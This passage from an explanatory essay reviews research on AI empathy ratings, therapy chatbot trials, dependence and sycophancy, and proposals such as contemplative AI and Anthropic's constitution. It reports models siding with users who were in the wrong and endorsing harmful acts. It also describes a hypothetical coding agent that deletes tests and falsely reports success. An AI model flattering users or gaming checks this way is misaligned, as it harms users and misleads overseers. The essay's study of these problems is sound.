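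*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also found the chatbot's answers more empathic. The researchers then coded the answers' content. The chatbot did more to validate patients' feelings, encourage follow-up and praise people for seeking help, and it gave more medical information. The doctors were more directive and seemed more hurried. A caring doctor at the end of a shift may leave out praise and validation that a program can always include, so these ratings partly measure how fully and considerately someone writes.

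Newer models still do well on such questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians. They gave the physicians' replies more negative ratings than the models' in nine of ten categories, including empathy. But GPT-5 did noticeably worse than Gemini on empathy, so people won't necessarily find an advanced model's writing warm.

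*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with stronger human responders in four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it was compassionate, reflected the writer's emotional state and avoided being impersonal, and then picked the better one.

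In the first experiment, with 54 participants, the human replies came from the best five of ten people recruited online. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies averaged 3.50. For the third and fourth experiments, the researchers recruited five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The second and third experiments varied whether participants knew who had written each reply.

| Human writers | Participants | AI's lead in compassion, author hidden | AI's lead, author shown | AI reply preferred, hidden / shown |
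|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five of ten people recruited online | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% / 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% / 62% |

In the fourth experiment, all 58 participants knew who had written each response, and they still rated GPT-4's as more compassionate than the volunteers' (an average of 3.91 against 3.41). When they rated understanding, validation and caring separately, the gap was widest for caring (3.24 against 2.69). GPT-4's lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones, which matters because compassion is a response to suffering and half of the accounts described something pleasant.

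Five volunteers is a small sample of crisis workers. They also train for the telephone, where much depends on tone of voice and silence. In a supplementary comparison, readers found the volunteers' written replies no more compassionate than those of the five amateurs, so the experiment didn't test the volunteers in their area of expertise. The participants were also onlookers, and a reply that seems caring to an onlooker may seem impersonal to the person in trouble.

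Evaluators may also recognise a chatbot's answers when the author's name is hidden. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers to questions about medicines, and its evaluators correctly identified at least 98.6 per cent of the chatbot's answers, which had a median length of 186 words against 77 for the physicians'. But Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite a study in which therapists could tell transcripts of human therapy from transcripts of chatbot therapy only 53.9 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In the Toronto experiments, the labels changed the ratings a good deal, so at least some participants must have been unsure who wrote the responses when there were no labels.

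### The same words under another name

When participants were told who wrote each reply, GPT-4's lead shrank by more than half in both experiments. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had already found a similar effect of labels among people who received replies themselves. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, AI replies in that study made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both because the two effects cancelled out.

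*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, is a cleaner test because it keeps the wording of replies the same and changes only who is said to have written them. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the empathic replies, and the researchers attributed some of them to a person. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them, according to Hebrew University's summary (2025). This effect appeared with replies of different lengths and with different language models. Some participants also suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI, and they gave lower ratings.

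The effect can be quite small. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that the researchers labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. People rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice, with a *d* of 0.27. This statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary:

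*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen reader of the advice labelled as human would rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader of the advice labelled as AI about 58 per cent of the time. If the label had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Advice labelled as joint work was rated as low as advice labelled as AI, so a doctor who discloses using a chatbot may lose the whole advantage of the human label.

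These results are consistent with the finding that people rate AI replies higher, because a rating reflects both the words and the reader's belief about who wrote them. In the Toronto experiments, GPT-4's wording raised ratings more than the human label did, so its replies were rated higher even when they were labeled as AI. In the repeat of Ayers's study, the two advantages added up, and participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

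The label effect may be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because identical words can deserve different responses depending on who says them. "I know how you feel" is informative from a widow and much less so from someone who has never lost anyone. Perry's view that empathy matters partly because it is demanding for the giver fits her and Rubin's data fairly well, since the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. The medical study suggests that some plain distrust of AI is also involved. People found the advice labelled as AI just as easy to understand, but they also thought it less reliable (*d* = 0.28), and reliability has nothing to do with whether the author feels anything.

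People's choices differ from their ratings. Participants in Rubin and Perry's studies consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately. The title of a later paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describes the same conflict. Perhaps people rate a reply mostly on its wording, but when they choose whom to turn to, they also want someone to know what has happened to them.

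People's beliefs about who is responding may matter less to whether a conversation helps them. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and got about the same emotional benefit whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine. Part of what people gain from a chatbot may therefore come from putting their troubles into words, whoever is listening.

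### What the therapy trials compared

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, one that composes its own replies. The Dartmouth researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use a chatbot called Therabot on their phones and put the rest on a waiting list. The users' symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, and users said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

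The 51 per cent compares users with themselves before the trial, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to answer advertisements for treatment when they feel particularly bad. After four weeks, users' scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by about 6.1 points, while the scores of people on the waiting list had fallen by about 2.6. The fairest estimate of Therabot's effect is the difference of 3.5 points, which is still substantial.

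Comparing Therabot's users with people on a waiting list can't show what caused those 3.5 points. The users expected help, received daily prompts and spent time thinking about their problems, and any of these might have helped even if the program had shown no compassion. People who know they are waiting for treatment may also put off other things that would do them good. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Heinz and colleagues credit Therabot's basis in established therapies, its constant availability and its personal, open-ended dialogue. But every user got all three, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The trial also had no group treated by human therapists, so the claim in Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help* that such bots are as effective as therapists relies on a comparison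 with other researchers' trials, which had different patients.

Kuta and colleagues' trial, published in April 2026, had a more informative design. They assigned 147 adults, none of whom was in psychiatric treatment, to one of three groups. For three weeks, 44 were to have regular sessions with a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small practical steps, and 60 were to talk to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43, the control group, only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbot groups became less depressed than the control group by one measure (*d* = 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither improved significantly more than the control group on a second measure of depression, on anxiety or on well-being.

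Because one group used ordinary ChatGPT, the trial could also test whether the therapeutic design added anything. Kuta and colleagues detected no difference, but that isn't good evidence that the chatbots work equally well. They planned a trial only large enough to detect a very large effect, and 39 per cent of the therapy group completed all the sessions, against 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group. Everyone also knew which group they were in. Testing whether the replies themselves help would require a comparison group that spent the same time on something like a diary, with the same reminders and expectation of feeling better.

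McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, came closer to this by giving one group an app and the control group a standard PDF workbook of CBT exercises. CBT teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that keep them anxious or low. Because the control group also had exercises to do, having exercises can't by itself explain an advantage for the app, though the app's novelty still might.

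Reviews that pool many trials report similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found that the chatbots reduced depression in ten studies with 1,301 participants (*d* = 0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety in eight studies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar effect on depression (0.43) in adolescents and young adults. The most reliable results came from retrieval-based chatbots, which select stored replies. Results for generative chatbots varied too much to rule out the possibility that they have no effect. Nobody thinks a program that selects stored replies feels compassion, so chatbots can evidently relieve some suffering without it.

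Small trials are also bad at detecting rare harm. Nobody in Kuta and colleagues' trial reported a safety incident, but when none of *n* users comes to harm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For the trial's 104 chatbot users, that limit is nearly 3 per cent. The true rate might be far lower, but a rate that high would be terrible for a product with millions of users. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss events like the suicides that relatives blame on chatbots in lawsuits, and people at the highest risk often can't enrol.

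### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, is one of the larger studies of regular chatbot use. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They measured loneliness and emotional dependence with standard questionnaires, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) identifies.

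Voice seemed at first to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did, but the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent, which is surprising if confiding in a machine makes people attached to it. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. People may come to rely on a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as what to cook or how to answer an email, without confiding in it.

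People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so participants who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot more. They did randomly assign voice and subject matter, which supports conclusions about the effects of those two factors. Since everyone in the study had a chatbot, the results can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of willing users to stop for a month.

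According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations and found users who had become emotionally dependent on Claude or treated it as an authority. These users had at first rated the problematic conversations favourably. The analysis had no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how many of them would otherwise have relied as heavily on a friend or some other source of guidance. It does show that users may rate a conversation favourably even when it is harming them.

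### When support means agreement

The easiest way to comfort someone after a quarrel is to tell them they were right. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) recounts that Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, became interested in this when students told her that their peers were using AI to draft break-up texts and that it quickly took their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often models side with users and how this affects people. They published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026.

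Researchers first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. When given a separate set of statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. One person had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour to see them suffer, and some models suggested that this was merely setting a boundary.

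For the Reddit posts, the researchers told the models to output only a verdict, so a model could not ask a question or say that both people had a point. The percentages for the harmful acts exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were usually the majority. The headline figure, that AI affirms people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans do, seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated. The researchers tested models available in the spring and summer of 2025. Developers have since replaced several of them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they have worked on the problem.

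The experiments on people, with 2,405 participants, matter more here. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

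In the third experiment, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where this willingness fell by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these, 75 per cent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met with agreement.

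Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted the source more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described the source as objective or fair. Neither a friendlier tone nor the label saying who wrote the reply changed their judgements of the conflict. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. So although the label effect seems to preserve people's opinion of human advisers, it doesn't seem to make people less susceptible to bad advice.

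Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because when they tried neutral replies people often took them as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from one version making people stubborn and how much from the other making them contrite. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot instructed to call their behaviour unacceptable could have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm in this respect, because the forum had judged the person to be wrong. All three experiments measured only what people said soon afterwards about what they should do. A single conversation can't show dependence, although wanting to come back is presumably how dependence starts.

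The researchers also found that the agreeable replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A reply can therefore show great concern for the user and none for anyone else. This is a strange kind of compassion, but a study that uses only the user's ratings will not detect the lack of concern for others.

### The letter that felt supportive

Suppose the woman who wants to cut off her brother gets such a reply. She reads that she has been patient for years, that nobody should have to put up with shouting in front of their children, and that choosing her own peace is not selfish. Each of these may be true. Then she gets the letter. She feels understood for the first time that week and would probably rate the reply very highly. An onlooker in a study like the Toronto one might well agree, since the reply is personal and both reflects and validates her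 emotions.

If she wanted an apology and an end to the loans, she is now worse off. The letter says she will not reply, so her brother has no way to apologise and little reason to try. He may ask their mother for money instead. The woman is now surer of her side of the story and less inclined to write to him again, and she knows she can turn to the AI after the next quarrel. A rating taken that night would not measure any of this, and months later she might still remember the conversation as the one time somebody took her side.

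A reply that asked what she would do if he paid the money back might have felt colder but helped her more. But if the brother is dangerous, a good friend would agree with her. A sycophantic model would agree in either case, so a researcher would have to vary the facts, as in Piran's test, or follow the family for longer than one evening to tell the model from a good friend.

### Ratings and motives

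Studies of this kind can establish whether readers find a model's replies compassionate and, with a suitable control group, whether using a chatbot leaves people better or worse off. They can't establish why the model produced the replies or whether it felt anything. The label experiments show this most clearly. In Rubin and Perry's studies, an AI wrote the replies, and participants found them more authentic when they wrongly believed a person had written them. The ratings changed although the author was the same, so they were not measuring what the author felt.

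Improvements in health are no better as evidence of a motive, because retrieval-based chatbots also produce them. We learn slightly more about the machine from the sycophancy experiments, because they involve cases where pleasing the user differs from helping them. But a single instruction turned GPT-4o from a defender into a critic, so its warmth in that conversation is weak evidence of any settled concern.

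Readers gave the Toronto volunteers lower marks for caring than they gave GPT-4. But the volunteers had trained to spend hours on the phone with strangers in crisis, which is better evidence that they care than anything in a paragraph they wrote for a study.

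## Can wisdom or compassion be built into AI?

Developers could try to make a model wise or compassionate by changing the instructions it is given before a conversation, the training that shapes its behavior, or the design of the system around it. Researchers have proposed all three approaches, but so far they have mostly tested instructions, which are the easiest to change.

### Four principles from Buddhism

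In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), later renamed *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues draw on Buddhism to address alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. They doubt that rules and oversight can restrain a machine that far surpasses its overseers, any more than a novice can outmanoeuvre a chess grandmaster. They would rather shape how the machine represents itself and the world, so that it acts well without anyone forcing it to.

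They state their principles partly in the mathematics of active inference. On this theory, a brain or machine keeps a model of its surroundings, and it perceives and acts to make its predictions match what it observes.

Mindfulness is the practice of noticing what one's mind is doing without being carried along by it. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a level of processing that monitors where the levels below direct their attention and corrects them. While a model was writing the woman's letter to her brother, such a level might detect that the model had begun to aim for her approval.

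Emptiness is the Mahāyāna teaching that nothing has a fixed essence of its own. One need not be a Buddhist to accept this about a machine's beliefs and goals, which are approximations that come from its training. Laukkonen and colleagues want the machine to hold them lightly. In their equation, the system makes the following quantity as small as it can:

*F* = ∫ *q*(*s*) log [ *q*(*s*) ÷ ( *p*(*o*|*s*) × *p*(*s*)^*α* ) ] d*s*

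Here *s* is the state of the world, *o* is what the system observes, and *p*(*s*) is its earlier belief. The term *p*(*o*|*s*) is the probability of the observation in each possible state, and *q*(*s*) is the system's new belief. The number *α* sets how much the earlier belief counts. When *α* is 1, the system follows the ordinary rules of probability, and at lower values the new evidence has more influence.

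Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure, from what the woman has written, that her brother will go on exploiting her. Suppose it then learns that he has started treatment for gambling, which is three times as likely if he is changing as if he isn't. The model's confidence drops to 75 per cent if *α* is 1 and to 50 per cent if *α* is ½.

Neither figure is wiser in itself. A system with a very low *α* would disregard years of unpaid loans because of one good week. Active inference also treats goals as a kind of prior belief, and the equation doesn't distinguish bad goals from good ones. A setting that weakened a machine's attachment to counting sand would also weaken its attachment to avoiding cruelty.

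Non-duality extends emptiness to the boundary between self and other. Laukkonen and colleagues want a machine to treat this boundary as a practical convenience and to be less confident that its interests are separate from everyone else's, while still keeping track of which actions are its own. A machine that saw itself this way should have less reason to seek power or defend itself against people. But it might also take over decisions that belong to them, as a mother who can't separate her son's life from her own may love him and still run his life for him.

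Boundless care is concern for all beings without favourites. Mathematically, it means giving extra weight to signs of others' distress, so that the machine treats their suffering as an error to correct. This principle has to supply a motive that the first three principles lack. Laukkonen and colleagues use "cold wisdom" for insight without compassion, and "dumb compassion" for a drive to help without insight into the causes of distress. They also want benevolent goals to cover the long term as well as the short term, as when a parent has to let a child struggle. Without long-term goals, a machine might correct its error by getting people to stop complaining instead of relieving their distress.

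### From principles to training

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest three ways to build these principles in. The most ambitious is a new kind of system designed around active inference, but they admit that applied work on the theory is at an early stage. In the meantime, developers could modify existing models, for example by making a model's internal activity more similar when it processes statements about itself and about others. They cite an earlier experiment in which this reduced deception.

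Another method adapts Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions. Laukkonen and colleagues would add a charter of contemplative clauses and a second program to catch answers that violate it. One sample clause reads "Regard every being's suffering as your own signal of misalignment". Another would have the model treat every directive in its constitution as a context-dependent guideline. That clause could backfire, because people who try to talk a model out of its safety rules usually argue that their case is an exception.

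Developers could also reward a model for contemplative steps in its written reasoning, such as noticing a bias or dropping a rigid assumption. But the model may learn to write these steps without them making any difference. Rewarding a model for naming its strategy, which Johnson and colleagues discuss, has the same weakness. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the risk of superficial compliance and call for regular audits.

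### What the prompts did

In their experiments, Laukkonen and colleagues only added text to requests, rather than using any of these methods. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how models respond to potentially harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request under seven conditions and also graded the answers out of 100.

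| Text added to the request | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| A separate step of reflecting on prior beliefs | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The gain from all four principles had an effect size (*d*) of 0.96. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer from that condition would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary answer about 75 per cent of the time. Only the gain from emptiness alone was small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

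The grading makes these numbers hard to interpret. GPT-4o marked its own work, and 40 per cent of the mark was for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance. An average rise of 38 points on those three criteria would produce the whole gain from the combined prompt, even if the answers were no safer. The combined prompt also includes instructions to be honest about uncertainty and compassionate towards everyone affected, which partly overlap with the grading criteria. Since the baseline had no added text, the experiment can't show whether the Buddhist content mattered. An equally long request to think carefully about possible harm might have raised the scores as much.

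One pair of answers shows what scores well on the scale. When someone asks for the easiest way to impugn a person's moral character, GPT-4o's ordinary answer explains how, with a caution about fairness. Its contemplative answer recommends understanding, compassion and mutual respect instead. The contemplative answer is better if the user wants to spread lies about a neighbour, but useless if the user is a lawyer who has to cross-examine a dishonest witness.

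The later version of the paper adds a prisoner's dilemma experiment. Laukkonen and colleagues report that contemplative prompts increased cooperation and the players' joint reward, with a *d* above 7. This is far larger than 0.96, but repeated runs of the same model in a simple game may vary very little, in which case even a moderate change in its moves can produce a very large *d*.

In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the software developer Shimo describes an informal rerun in which three fairly small models played 20 rounds against each of six programmed opponents. The smallest model cooperated in 52.5 per cent of rounds without the four principles in its prompt and 99.2 per cent with them. The other two rose from 61.7 to 70 per cent and from 75 to 87.5 per cent. Shimo suggests that more intelligent models resist this kind of prompt, but the evidence is thin because each model had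 only one trial and the two larger models already cooperated more without the principles.

One of the six opponents betrayed its partner in every round. The smallest model, with the principles in its prompt, cooperated with this opponent 19 times out of 20 and lost by 96 points to 1. This looks like the woman's years of lending money to her brother, and it fits Laukkonen and colleagues' own description of dumb compassion. Yet it would count as a near-perfect result if compassion were measured by the rate of cooperation.

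### What a prompt can show about a disposition

A prompt, like any conversation, does not change a model's trained settings, so its effect ends when the text is gone. The experiments show that GPT-4o could already write gentler and more cautious answers, and that a page of text was enough to make it do so. This finding is about the model's output. A different page might produce the opposite, as when one instruction turned GPT-4o from a defender into a critic.

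Researchers can check whether a model has its own leaning toward compassion by also prompting it to be selfish. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could act on prompts for selfishness and competitiveness as well as for altruism and cooperation. Playing every role equally well would have shown skill at following instructions. The model would have shown some sign of its own leaning only if it had been harder to make selfish than generous.

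One could argue that because companies give their chatbots standing instructions, we should judge the model and its instructions together. People also keep reminders of how they mean to live, and we don't think less of a monk's patience because he recites his vows every morning. This is a fair point about products. A chatbot that read the four principles before every conversation might treat its users consistently well. But it would have to keep to them when a user argued against them for an hour, and a clause telling it to hold every directive lightly would make that harder.

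Laukkonen and colleagues themselves call the experiment a pilot. They describe prompting as an extrinsic method and hope to move to intrinsic ones.

### Care as the driver of intelligence

Their idea of boundless care builds on *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and three others. Doctor and colleagues reject the usual separation between intelligence and care. They propose comparing all agents, evolved or engineered, by the range of things they can care about.

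They call the region of space and time that an agent's goals can cover its cognitive light cone. A bacterium pursues sugar a tiny distance away, over minutes. A dog may be concerned with its street this afternoon, but it can't be concerned with the next town in two months. A person can work for a peace that she won't live to see. In this account, care is a concern to relieve stress, which is roughly the gap between how things are and how the agent needs or wants them to be. An agent's cone grows when the agent takes on stress beyond its own, as the cells of a body do when they maintain an organ together.

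For Doctor and colleagues, the bodhisattva's vow to free all beings removes the limits of the cone, because it includes everyone, however far away or far in the future. It also commits the person to learning, since nobody who takes the vow can fulfil it, and keeping it means acquiring whatever knowledge and skill it turns out to require. They recommend the vow as a design principle for AI. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that scaling up intelligence and scaling up compassion become "synonymous".

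If that were right, a very intelligent agent could not be indifferent to other beings, so the first premise of the argument from ends would be false. But the proposal uses "care" in two senses. In the broad sense, an agent cares about whatever its goals cover. The size of its light cone measures how far those goals reach, and malicious goals can reach as far as kind ones. A tyrant who wants to control everyone on earth for a thousand years has a vast light cone, and so does a machine whose goal is to count the sand on every beach that will ever exist.

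In the narrower sense, care means wanting others to be free of suffering. An agent with boundless care of this sort could not be a tyrant. But if intelligence is defined as care, the sand-counting machine is unintelligent by definition, although it could still outplan everyone who tried to stop it. To this extent, Doctor and colleagues redefine a word, since people would need another word for the machine's ability and could ask all the old questions about how that ability is related to compassion.

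They also claim, independently of the definition, that caring about more things may make an agent more capable. Because they care, the parents of a child with a rare disease sometimes learn more about it than their doctor knows. A developer might similarly find that a system with wide concerns explores more and learns better than one with narrow concerns. That would be an important discovery, but it would not refute the argument from ends, because care could produce intelligence even if intelligence does not require compassion. The little evidence on whether intelligence produces care is not encouraging. In some recent experiments, models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in games that reward selfishness.

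### Judgement, rules and a layer above them

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and uses it in training. In the 2026 version, the company says that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that it hopes Claude will be good and wise. Part of the reasoning is that training a model to follow a narrow rule may affect its behaviour more broadly. If a developer taught a model always to recommend professional help when anyone mentioned their feelings, even when this did the person no good, the model might come to act in general as if protecting itself mattered more than helping people.

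This is an attempt to train a disposition, and it resembles Aristotle's view that people acquire character by practising good actions. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It also asks Claude, for now, to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even where this might conflict with its own ethical judgement. An Aristotelian may find that odd, since a wise person acts on their own judgement, but a wise person can also have good reason to accept supervision. A new surgeon may accept it without doubting every decision she makes, because she knows that neither she nor the hospital can yet tell which of her habits are bad. A model whose training went slightly wrong would be in a similar position, and a wise model would presumably accept oversight for the same reason.

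The constitution leaves open whether Claude is conscious, so it does not claim that Claude has compassion in the full sense. It also describes Anthropic's aims, and only Claude's behaviour can show whether training achieves them.

*Architectural Wisdom* takes the opposite approach and relies on structure. Its main example is a software agent told to clean up a collection of code. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Each deletion makes the collection tidier, but the programmers needed the tests to find out whether something was broken.

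The proposed remedy is a layer that examines a goal before the system pursues it. It makes three things explicit: the period over which to count consequences (*H*), the people whose interests count (*R*), and the losses that nobody could undo (*I*). The layer then replaces the original goal *U* with a revised one:

*U*′ = *T*(*U*; *H*, *R*, *I*)

Three more components check whether the action has legitimate authority, resolve conflicts, and let people revise the rules. When the checks conflict, the system can pause, refer the case to a person, or choose a reversible step.

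Applied to the woman's request, *H* would be years, *R* would include her children and her brother, and *I* would record that she can't unsend a letter. The obvious reversible step is for the system to write the letter tonight and suggest that she reread it in the morning. This would be excellent advice for many people, but it might be terrible for a woman whose brother is on his way over. Someone or something still has to judge which case this is, and how many years and which relatives to count. The layer makes sure that the system considers these questions, which is very useful, but wisdom lies mostly in answering them well.

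The paper presents itself as a conceptual framework and gives no formulas for its measures of wisdom and no experimental results. Constitutional AI trains a model on revised answers, which changes what the model tends to do, but the paper describes it as a filter on outputs and so overstates how much its own approach differs.

### Compassionate machines in health care

In *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, Graves and Compson (2024) argue that developers of medical AI should make the relief of suffering an explicit aim. They think developers currently pursue it through substitutes, and that financial pressure for efficiency will produce systems patients can't trust. They define suffering as an unpleasant or anguished experience of losing, or being threatened with losing, some part of oneself. This definition covers both a patient's pain and her fear of losing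 her independence.

They agree with one critic, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that care of the elderly by robots alone would be dystopian, even if the patients preferred it. But they regard some robotic care as inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible. They also mention research on elderly people in Japan, some of whom prefer a robot's care because they don't feel obliged to do anything in return. Perry argues that attention is worth more when it demands more of the person giving it, but someone who needs help every day may be tired of needing so much from others.

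Graves and Compson also think that engineers' picture of a mind limits what they try to build. Much AI research is based on the idea of an independent individual who is good at logic. Researchers who started from a self that exists through its relationships, as many people in East Asia and elsewhere do, might find a compassionate machine easier to imagine. This may well affect which machines people build and welcome, but it doesn't settle whether those machines would be compassionate.

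Their main practical difficulty is that training needs something to measure. They point out that health care has many measures, such as health outcomes and physiological responses. These are better than most, but they are still proxies for relief of suffering, and a heavy sedative improves several of them. A system that learned to lower a patient's recorded distress might learn to soothe her when it should call a doctor.

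### Compassion in the makers

All of these proposals would put compassion, or something that serves the same purpose, into the machine. Kailash Satyarthi, who shared the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaigns against child labour, instead asks the people who make and control AI to be compassionate. They can do this without a theory of machine feeling, and because they can also refuse, they can be blamed if they do.

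Either kind of compassion can exist without the other. Kind and conscientious people may build a companion that leaves lonely users lonelier, because they can mean well without knowing what months of use will do, and an indifferent company may build something that helps. The makers' motives still affect their later decisions. When a team learns that users rate flattery highest, it has to decide whether to keep training on those ratings, and a team that cares about its users has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on sales.

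Laukkonen and colleagues worry that companies will label products "mindful" or "compassionate" as branding. They suggest independent inspection, like the certification of organic food. But while an inspector can check a farm for pesticides, it is much less clear what an inspector of compassion would look for in a model.

### Robots and chatbots in temples

Buddhist communities have already built their own machines, and the makers' claims are mostly more modest than the headlines. In 2019 the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a robot in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Mindar gives a scripted sermon on the Heart Sutra, a short Mahāyāna text about emptiness, and can't hold a conversation. Tensho Goto, a priest at the temple, hoped that AI would one day let it grow in wisdom. He also argued that because Buddhism is a path to follow rather than a belief in a god, it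 doesn't matter much whether a machine teaches it.

On that view, Mindar does not need compassion to do its job. It is closer to a statue of Kannon. Such statues have no feelings either, but people have become kinder in front of them for centuries.

A team at Kyoto University led by Seiji Kumagai developed BuddhaBot, which answers questions using Buddhist scriptures. The team presents it as a way for people to access the teachings. That claim is about the program's output and usefulness, so it can be true even if the program understands nothing. However, an error from a bot named after the Buddha may do more harm than the same error from an ordinary search engine.

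In a bolder case, Jundo Cohen, a Zen teacher who lives in Japan, ordained the chatbot Emi Jido as a novice priest. He presents it as having much to learn. A human novice takes vows, and a vow is an intention about the rest of one's life. If the chatbot has no intentions, it has taken no vows, but the ceremony may have bound the people responsible for it, because they have told the public what standard they expect it to meet.

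Some of the people behind these ideas know one another. *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a London symposium, held a month after the Mind and Life Dialogue, where 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed whether Buddhist views of interdependence and emptiness could make AI safer. Fionn Inglis, one of Laukkonen's co-authors, helps run the network that met there. Practitioners bring knowledge that engineers lack, but people who have spent years on a practice may be inclined to favour it. No sceptical team has yet repeated the GPT-4o experiment with independent judges.

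### Whether anyone should try

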